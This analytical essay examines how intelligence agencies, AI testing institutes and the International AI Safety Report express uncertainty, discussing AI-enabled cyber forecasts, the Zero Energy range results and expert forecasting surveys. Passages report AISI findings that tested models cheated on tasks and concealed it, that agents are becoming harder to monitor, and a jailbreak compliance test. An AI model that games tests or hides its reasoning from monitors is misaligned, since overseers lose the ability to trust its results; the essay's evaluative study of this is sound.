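Analysts use these words instead of figures such as 55% because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure would look too precise. The ranges stop readers from choosing their own meanings. They also discipline the writers, who should avoid saying only that something "might" happen. An analyst who uses other language about probability should explain it, according to the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office develops standards for the profession.)

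The IPCC and the British yardstick define some of the same words differently. A climate scientist can call an event with a 1% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would say it has a "remote chance". Unlike the IPCC's scale, the yardstick has gaps between its terms, so it has no word for 22% or 52%. The gaps do little harm, because an analyst without statistics can hardly tell 22% from 25%. "Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead outsiders, who might use it for a chance of one in ten.

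Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. Alongside the rating, they should explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Readers can then tell whether confidence is low because information is scarce or because the subject is changing quickly.

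The yardstick is too coarse for rare catastrophes, because "remote chance" covers everything from 5% down to almost nothing. British officials draw finer distinctions when they choose scenarios for the national security risk assessment. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a scenario can qualify if there is evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. On the yardstick, that chance and a 5% chance are both "remote", although 5% is 5,000 times higher.

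### Forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

In October 2023, the UK government (2023) released a discussion paper on frontier AI for the Bletchley summit, with a note that it "does not represent government policy". One annex, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, uses the yardstick's terms and reproduces the scale. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, used the yardstick again in two assessments. They were the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, and the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025. Some of the main forecasts were these:

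| Date | Forecast | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| October 2023 | Threats will emerge that nobody has anticipated | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| May 2025 | Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
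| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will appear by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| May 2025 | There will be a technical surprise | Likely | 55–75% |

The second forecast deals with ignorance better than OpenAI's sample scorecard of the same year, which rated "unknown unknowns" as a low risk. Officials could judge from experience that some unanticipated threats would appear, even though they could not describe them or say how bad they would be.

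They were less definite about weapons, writing that generative AI "has the potential" to help terrorists with weapons development and "could accelerate" the fall of existing barriers. The yardstick term in that discussion, "almost certainly", qualifies the claim that dependence on physical supply chains would continue to hamper sophisticated physical attacks. They did not say how likely an attack was.

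In January 2024, the NCSC also rated how much AI would help attackers, on a scale from "minimal uplift" to "significant uplift". Opportunistic criminals, for example, would get significant uplift in phishing and similar tricks, though from a low base. This scale describes the size of an effect, while the yardstick describes its probability. One cell of the NCSC's table mixes the two, listing a "realistic possibility of uplift" for the most capable states in making malicious software, with no size given.

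The NCSC also assumed throughout the assessment that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning systems advanced enough to transform society. Its likelihoods are therefore conditional on there being no breakthrough. It said this assumption needed regular review but did not say how probable a breakthrough was. Suppose an attack method has a 30% chance of appearing if there is no breakthrough and a 90% chance if there is one. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance, the overall probability is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%, or 36%, which is above the range for "unlikely".

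Neither NCSC assessment includes a confidence rating. This omission matters most in the May 2025 assessment, where the NCSC called fully automated attacks "unlikely" and technical surprise "likely". Both statements can be true, since the surprise might come somewhere else. But a forecast deserves less confidence in a field where surprises are likely than in a stable one, and the NCSC could have used a rating to tell readers this.

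Public statements have sometimes been worded more loosely than the assessments. In a press release about the January 2024 assessment, the NCSC announced that AI was "expected to increase the global ransomware threat". (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The wording in the assessment itself was that AI would "likely contribute" to that threat, which leaves up to a 45% chance that it would not. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, used a phrase that isn't on the yardstick when he warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Even where the terms are correct, it is hard to know how literally to take them. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "unlikely" to fundamentally change the goals of hostile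 actors, which on the yardstick means there is roughly a 30% chance that it will, though the writer may not have meant that.

Still, people can check forecasts like these against events, which they cannot do with "very low but not negligible". In May 2025 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, and added that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One success shows little about the forecasters' accuracy. Somebody would have to score dozens of their "highly likely" forecasts to find out whether such events happen 80% to 90% of the time. The NCSC has continued to publish forecasts, and its *Artificial intelligence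 and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the projections to 2028.

### Reporting what a model did

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model solved 35%. An ordinary 95% interval for o1's score runs from about 30% to 60%, although comparing the models challenge by challenge, as Miller recommends, would be more precise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 32.5%, one challenge fewer than the best earlier model. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. This caveat mainly concerns elicitation, since testers with more time might have gotten better performance from the models.

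The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. With a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure one complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, a gap too wide to be plausibly due to chance. But the result depends on the technique, and a better one would probably have raised the American figure. The compliance rates also don't measure how much harm the answers would help anyone do.

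AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. By then models could complete about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes the results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". This clearly warns that the results may not carry over to real use, but it doesn't indicate whether real attackers would do better or worse than the models did in testing.

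### Zero Energy

AISI's December 2026 report on two OpenAI models shows how much test conditions can matter. AISI had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that designing, building and securing it took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find and exploit its own way into a company network with no deliberately planted route.

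Earlier ranges contained a weak path planted for models to find. Such a test shows whether a model can follow a route that the test's designers already know about. When no path is planted, the model may reveal a route that the designers missed, so the test also reduces threat-model uncertainty and, to a small extent, ignorance. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

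| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results leave little sampling uncertainty about the models' ability to break into this particular network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its true success rate at 78%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's missing twelfth run to an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model's performance. Even if AISI had counted that run as a failure, the lower bound for GPT-6 Astra would be 66%.

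Uncertainty intervals mattered more for some of AISI's other results. An earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended company network. The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on that range. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

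Repeated runs on Zero Energy can't show how the models would do against other networks. If Zero Energy were a random draw from all well-defended company networks, a model's success against it would show, with 95% confidence, only that the model could break into at least 5% of them. AISI instead tried to build a difficult example, so the result is more informative than that bound suggests, but the extra information comes from expert judgement about the design, not from the number of runs.

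Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three further conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error had given the model a head start through extra access. Each condition bears on a different question:

| Condition | Main kind of uncertainty | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Safeguard | Overstates what a user of the public version could do |
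| No active defenders | Transfer | Overstates success against a company that monitors its network |
| Extra access from a setup error | Transfer | Overstates success for an attacker who starts without that access |
| A single simulated network | Transfer | Could overstate or understate success elsewhere |

AISI deliberately tested the models with their safeguards off. This reduced uncertainty about whether the tests drew out the models' full capabilities, but left open how well the safeguards would hold. AISI warned prominently in both the technical abstract and the accompanying blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

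The setup error is different because it was unintentional. Only more tests could show whether the extra access it gave the model saved an hour or made the whole attack possible. The comparison between models may still be valid. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed every time, the newer models did improve, even though the task's absolute difficulty is uncertain.

GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate was already 100%, so better tools or expert help could not have raised it, but they might have made the attack faster or cheaper, or let the model break into something harder. A cyber range that a model always completes gives a lower limit on its ability but no upper one, which is also the weakness of METR's supply of long tasks.

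Defenders should take only limited comfort from these conditions, because each attempt costs just $168. Suppose safeguards and a security team together cut the success rate to 10% per attempt. Twenty attempts would cost $3,360 and, if independent, would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since a security team that catches one attack can prepare for the next, but an attacker could spread the attempts over twenty companies.

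### When the test itself is harder to trust

AISI has warned that a model may also appear capable of a difficult task when it has actually cheated by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment. Every model that AISI tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while a model that recognises a test and holds back looks less capable or better behaved. Testers therefore need a reliable way to see what happened during a run.

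On 2 December 2026, the day after the Zero Energy report, AISI published evidence that AI agents are getting harder to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) examines how likely monitors are to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's blog post about the same research, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), uses "several" instead of "many", a small discrepancy that a fixed vocabulary for quantities would have prevented.

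The finding concerns oversight of agents in use, but it also affects confidence in tests. If investigators can learn less from a model's reasoning, finding nothing suspicious there is weaker evidence that the model did not cheat, recognise the test or hide what it could do. AISI would naturally express this by giving future test results a lower confidence rating, but it has no equivalent of the analysts' three confidence ratings.

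AISI was also surprised by the Zero Energy results. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He gave no date or probability, so nobody can measure how wrong the expectation was. Twice in two days, the institute disclosed that things had changed faster than it expected, which is useful evidence about forecast uncertainty. These disclosures would be more useful if AISI published a forecast with each new range, such as the chance that a model will beat the range within six months.

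### A capability or a risk?

AISI's main finding about Zero Energy, that the models "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help", describes a capability. AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, but that rating marks a capability threshold, not a probability of harm. The NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which describes progress in frontier AI as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations", and the agency urged them to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The phrase does not specify how much the risk has changed.

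Testers have good reasons to be this restrained. AISI chose the network and the model's settings, so it can vouch for what happened there. It knows much less about who will try to attack a company, whether they can get past the model's safeguards, and how well the company will respond. Any overall probability would depend mostly on judgements about these questions, but readers might treat it as a measurement. Readers can also mistake a headline's judgement for a measurement. CAISI announced its DeepSeek results as showing "shortcomings and risks", although its jailbreaking test measured only how often models complied with requests.

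When an institute refrains from drawing further conclusions, someone with less information has to draw them. A hospital's head of security, for example, must decide whether the Zero Energy result justifies new spending, and will probably know less than AISI about the test and less than the NCSC about attackers. They could mistake "12 out of 12" for the chance of a successful attack, or dismiss the whole result because the safeguards were off.

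In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027. AISI has since found two models that can compromise a hardened network by themselves, but only in a simulation that had no defenders and gave the models a head start. This result doesn't settle whether the forecast was right, because the forecast concerned what attackers would develop and use. Even a real attack of this kind would not prove the NCSC wrong, since events with a 30% chance often happen. An analyst who saw the test results should presumably raise the estimate, but neither agency's headline finding includes a new one.

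The yardstick's terms could fill part of this gap, but they are hard to combine. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if three things happen: a criminal group gets a capable model without working safeguards, its target is no better defended than Zero Energy, and the target's staff fail to stop the attack in time. If an analyst judges each step "likely" given the ones before it, the combined probability could be anywhere from 0.55³ to 0.75³, or 17% to 42%. This range runs from "highly unlikely" to "realistic possibility", so the analyst would have to judge the combined event directly as well as its parts. The NCSC, which reviewed the network's design and follows the attackers, is better placed than most readers to make that judgement.

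## How does the International AI Safety Report express uncertainty and disagreement?

Unlike test reports and intelligence assessments, the International AI Safety Report only summarises other people's research, and those researchers often disagree. IPCC reports do the same job with fixed scales of likelihood and confidence, but none of the three editions of the AI Safety Report uses such a scale. The 2026 edition's glossary does not define "likelihood" or "confidence".

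Readers therefore have to guess what probability a word like "likely" stands for. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that AI adoption is "likely" still below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that energy shortages will "likely" not stop the growth of computing power for training before 2030. A survey could check the first claim now, while the second is a forecast about a whole industry. In IPCC reports "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and in British intelligence assessments it means 55–75%, but Bengio and colleagues do not indicate which is closer to their usage.

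The methods have changed from one publication to the next:

| Date | Publication | Main ways of expressing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, 75 experts | Groups of experts with opposing views; a "Differing views" section |
| January 2025 | First full report, 96 experts | Groups of experts; evidence gaps; a late note on new results |
| October and November 2025 | Two Key Updates | Newer evidence between editions |
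| February 2026 | Second full report, over 100 experts | Evidence gaps in every section; scenarios; numerical forecasts |

### Groups of experts

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) warned readers that it would often offer no confident views, because scientists were still forming a consensus. It described the methods for assessing AI risk as too new for good quantitative analysis. Instead, it often expressed uncertainty by grouping experts by opinion. On the pace of progress, some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

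These two groups could overlap, since someone can believe that a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome and also that extremely rapid progress is possible. People in the second group may hardly agree with each other either, because "possible" might mean a 2% chance and "likely" a 70% chance.

The January 2025 edition has a clearer passage on loss of control, meaning that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts considered this implausible and some considered it likely. Others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. The last view at least separates likelihood from severity. But readers cannot tell how many experts held each view, which greatly affects the average estimate. Suppose "implausible" means a 0.1% chance, "modest" 5% and "likely" 70%. The passage would be accurate if the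 three groups were equally large, which gives an average of 25%, or if 90% of the experts said "implausible", 8% "modest" and 2% "likely", which gives about 2%.

The phrase "some experts" also does not show how much those experts know about the question. The interim report used only research that met certain standards, such as a clear account of its methods and limitations. This kept out weak work, but readers could not tell how strong the accepted work was. The only other indication was an asterisk beside references from AI companies. Bengio expected the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about "how compelling particular pieces of research are", which is close to what the IPCC means by confidence.

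The interim report was more helpful about why experts disagree. It traced many of the disputes to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks, how well this would work, and how fast AI would advance. Two experts might therefore agree about what an uncontrolled AI system could do and still disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, because only one of them expects governments to act. An estimate that assumes government action is awkward to give to a government, because it no longer holds if ministers read that a catastrophe is unlikely and decide they need not act. The report could avoid this by giving two likelihoods, one with strong safeguards and one without.

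Dividing experts into groups also hides how unsure each of them is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts about AI. On many questions, each expert gives a central, a lower and a higher estimate. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' doubt about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and differences between experts accounted for 51%. A sentence of the form "some experts expect this and others expect that" describes only the differences between experts.

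Naming the experts' professions would not have helped much, because the computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts, with few statistically significant differences. The reasons for disagreement are more useful, and Bengio and colleagues often give them in the 2026 edition. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect automation to be too widespread for that.

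### The "Differing views" section

The interim report also included a short section headed "Differing views". Bengio and the report's secretariat tried to reach consensus among the advisory panel, but members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their views printed. The section's two notes both came from Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe. He thought the report's tone was excessively negative and worried that policymakers would find the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission.

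Neither note is about how likely a risk is or how strong the evidence for it is. Elsewhere in the interim report, the contributors wrote that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". But only panel members could add notes, so a scientist on the writing team who thought loss of control was implausible could not record that view in one under their own name. The lack of notes from other panel members is also weak evidence that they agreed, since a government's nominee may have reasons not to object in public.

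Neither full edition has such a section. In 2025 the contributors repeated that they disagreed on both minor and major questions, but the 2026 edition states only that "contributors differ on some points". They may have agreed more by then, or the new edition's narrower scope may have removed some of the disputes. Readers cannot tell without a record of who disagreed about what.

### Results that arrive too late

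In a note at the front of the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio said "many experts, including myself", had thought out of reach. He listed risks that the results might affect, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but had no information to confirm or rule out major new ones.

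Bengio expressed forecast uncertainty unusually well here by identifying a specific expectation that had turned out to be wrong and admitting that he had shared it. Readers learn more from this than from an equally true general statement such as "The trajectory of AI is uncertain."

The two Key Updates also addressed the problem of outdated evidence by making publication more frequent. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. More frequent publication does not help, however, with questions that nobody has studied.

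### From "no strong evidence" to evidence gaps

In 2024, Bengio and his contributors found "no strong evidence" that current AI could help people make biological weapons. That phrase could mean that researchers had looked hard and found nothing, or had hardly looked. Later in the report, the contributors explained that only limited studies were available and that few people had assessed future large-scale threats. An IPCC author would have had to write "limited evidence", which rules out the first, more reassuring meaning.

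The findings on several risks have become more worrying since then, and the uncertainty has moved to different questions:

| Risk | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current AI helps; future threats hard to rule out | Developers could not exclude that new models might help novices; unclear how far material barriers still hold attackers back |
| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Criminals and state-linked groups actively use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
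| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current AI cannot cause it; disagreement about future AI | Current AI cannot cause it but is improving in relevant areas; tests could miss dangerous abilities |

The 2026 report's entry on biological weapons repeats the developers' phrase "cannot rule out", which has the same drawbacks here as in the developers' documents. Bengio and colleagues also warn that including a risk in the report does not mean it is likely or severe, so readers cannot infer a likelihood from either the phrase or the risk's inclusion.

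The International AI Safety Report states that harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity now have "robust empirical evidence", while the evidence for some risks from future AI comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This distinction in the quality of evidence amounts to a rough two-level confidence scale, though the report does not apply it to each claim.

They also list evidence gaps under a separate heading in each section. Bengio had already mentioned highlighting such gaps in his foreword to the 2025 edition. Several of the gaps in the 2026 chapter on capabilities correspond closely to the kinds of uncertainty that recur in developers' documents:

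| Evidence gap | Main kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Results depend heavily on the prompts used, so it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous | Elicitation |
| Nobody understands well how test scores relate to performance in the real world | Transfer |
| Researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain particular abilities | Forecast |
| Little evidence exists on whether AI that automates AI research would greatly speed up progress | Forecast and threat-model |

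A list like this is more useful than a statement that experts disagree, because it suggests what research to fund. But it doesn't show how much filling each gap would matter. A government that could fund only one study would want to know which one would be most likely to change its decision.

The International AI Safety Report also loses some of the uncertainty in its detailed discussion when it summarizes it. Near the end of the section on future capabilities, the report explains that, according to studies of past data, AI training becomes about three times more efficient each year, but that rates from two to six times are also possible. The key points at the start of the section project that efficiency will improve "two to six times" each year. Readers could take that for a rate that varies from year to year, when it is a single rate that nobody knows precisely. Over four years, a twofold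 annual gain compounds to 16-fold, a threefold gain to 81-fold and a sixfold gain to about 1,300-fold. The report states that progress at the upper end of the range could cut the computing power needed by 10 to 100 times by 2030, but those figures fit the lower half of the range.

The same section has two figures for how much computing power developers could use to train the largest models by 2030. One is 125 times as much as today and the other is roughly 3,000 times. Both are consistent with growth of five times a year, the first over three years and the second over five. Neither has a range, and a reader who saw only one would not know that the two differ by a factor of about 24.

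### Four scenarios for 2030

For the 2026 edition, the writers worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, on four scenarios for AI in 2030. Each has a description of what AI can do, an account of how it got there, and a historical comparison:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human support | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
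| Progress slows | A useful assistant that still cannot learn new skills robustly | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | The doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or exceeds people at intellectual work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

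Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, find little consensus among experts about which is most likely, and give no probabilities. This is a reasonable way to help a government prepare, because a ministry can ask whether its plans would work in each scenario without deciding which to expect, and the probabilities hardly matter if one policy works well in all four.

Probabilities matter when a policy is expensive and helps in only one scenario. A government that would pay for protection against the fourth scenario at a 30% chance might reasonably refuse at 2%, and the word "plausible" could describe either chance. Readers may also treat four scenarios without stated probabilities as equally likely, though nothing in the report suggests this.

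Murphy and colleagues did put numbers on three similar scenarios for 2030. The average expert on their panel gave a 28% chance to slow progress, with AI staying close to current levels, and a 23% chance to rapid progress. But the question asked experts to forecast which scenario the panel would choose in 2030, rather than which would happen. An expert who feels sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, might give the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, revised its report after a reader found an error connected with this kind of question. The percentages are therefore a poor substitute for the probabilities missing from the OECD scenarios.

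The four scenarios differ mainly in how far and how fast AI improves. They would be less useful for other surprises, such as AI that is superhuman at mathematics but still fails at ordinary office work, or an outcome nobody has listed.

Events since February are also relevant to the scenarios. In the first scenario, AI in 2030 is largely unchanged from 2025 and struggles to stay coherent over longer tasks. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours in early 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

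### Six years of progress in two

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study on whether AI could accelerate its own development. Participants estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments but need not know much about AI.

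METR (2025) ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute. It defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in the algorithms. If developers double the computing power and better algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in those six years.

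Progress "three times as fast" would require much more than three times the annual growth in effective compute. If computing power had grown fivefold and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, effective compute would have grown 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold over six years. To fit the same growth into two years, it would have to rise nearly 3,400-fold each year.

Forecasters also gave estimates on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month:

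| | AI forecasting experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 8 | 10 |
| Median estimate | 20% | 8% |
| Median if AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes this result as "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", but only the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved. The report calls the study a pilot but does not mention that it had only 18 participants. METR also warned that its experts did not represent AI specialists in general. Of these experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done research in machine learning.

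The median is the middle answer, or halfway between the two middle answers when the number of people is even. One extreme answer hardly affects it, which is why researchers often use it for forecasts. But it says nothing about how far apart the other answers are. Here are two invented sets of eight estimates with the same median of 20%:

| | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close agreement | 17, 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 20% | 20% |
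| Wide disagreement | 1, 2, 5, 15, 25, 40, 60, 90 | 20% | 30% |

A government might respond very differently to a group in which everybody thinks rapid acceleration is unlikely but worth preparing for than to a group in which one person nearly rules it out and another nearly takes it for granted. With the second group, the obvious next step is to ask those two people why they disagree. METR reported that participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, which made some of the combined figures fragile.

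The sample is also small. Even if the eight experts had been randomly chosen from people like them, a 95% interval for the whole group's median would have to stretch from the lowest answer to the highest. So the 0.5-point rise in the experts' median is far too small to interpret.

Medians also make it hard to follow any one forecaster's reasoning. If the same superforecaster gave both 8% and 18%, we could infer that they thought AI had at most a 44% chance of reaching the month-long milestone, because 18% of any higher chance would exceed 8%. But the two medians may come from different people. METR concluded that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The medians are consistent with this, and the experts may already have expected AI to reach the milestone.

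The groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. This was partly because the experts generally assumed that threefold acceleration meant AI could match people at nearly all intellectual work, and that such AI would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether threefold acceleration implied such AI, and doubted that it would transform energy use because they expected physical obstacles and human intervention.

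This is threat-model uncertainty, and it matters more to a government than the 12-point gap over the speed of research. The International AI Safety Report's section on future capabilities includes the forecasts about speed but not those about consequences.

### How the forecasts have fared

The 2026 edition also includes a forecast for FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Bengio and colleagues report that experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. These figures come from Murphy and colleagues, who asked each expert on a panel for a central estimate and took the median. The median would have been the same even if a quarter of the panel had expected far lower scores. 23% of the experts expected AI to solve at least 90% of the problems by 2030.

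Bengio and colleagues also understate the difficulty of the problems in the forecast by calling them "undergraduate-level". Murphy and colleagues compare them to problems that a doctoral student might spend several days on, and according to a technical supplement in the 2026 edition itself, about half are graduate level and another quarter are research level. A policymaker who relied on the "undergraduate-level" description would have thought the experts were predicting much slower progress than they were.

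The same panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The median expert gave this harder achievement a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. It happened in September 2026, when, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

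One surprise helps to show which experts to listen to, though it does not show that the panel was badly calibrated. For 2030, a quarter of the experts had given a chance of at least 50%, and another quarter had given 10% or less. If a reader had equally trusted an expert who said 50% and one who said 10%, then by Bayes' theorem the reader should have placed about 83% of that trust in the first expert and 17% in the second after the solution appeared. A reader who knew only the median of 20% could not make this adjustment.

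Other checks have given mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right for FrontierMath but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* mentions an earlier study in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three tests. When most errors are underestimates, the spread of forecasts understates the uncertainty, because even the highest forecasts may be too low.

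Past accuracy is not enough to choose between the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8% forecasts of accelerating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Those questions also covered subjects such as climate change and nuclear war, and none could test a forecast about an unprecedented acceleration in AI research.

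Trends can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, and that leading systems in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of about two and a half hours. On that trend, the task length would have reached four or five hours by February 2026, when the edition appeared. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was more than twice as long, and even the low end of its interval was above the trend.

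The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel has since revisited one of its original questions for the first time, in 2026. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. The medians in the February edition are worth checking before use, because the experts may no longer hold them.

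## What is the evidence dilemma, and what kind of uncertainty creates it?

In the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. He warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". A government that restricts an AI model, for example, may later find out that the model was harmless or that the restriction did not work. If the government waits for proof of danger, the proof may be a catastrophe. Bengio warned that waiting could leave society unprepared or "even make mitigation impossible".

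In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues said their work aimed to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. They warned that governments acting too early could entrench ineffective interventions or adopt harmful ones, and that waiting for conclusive data could leave society vulnerable to serious harm.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) adopted the term "evidence dilemma" in July 2026. The UN General Assembly had set up the panel the year before to assess AI regularly for member states. The panel's 40 members wrote in their first report that governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but that by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". The next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, and the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on urgent subjects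 in the meantime.

The three versions differ most on the drawbacks of acting early. In the 2025 version, "unnecessary" means that the danger might not exist. The 2026 version drops that word and adds "entrenching" and "harmful", which shifts the doubt from the danger to the remedy. The UN panel's summary names no drawbacks, so someone who read only the summary could conclude that there are none. A later chapter mentions only that decisions made now would have "insufficient scientific grounding".

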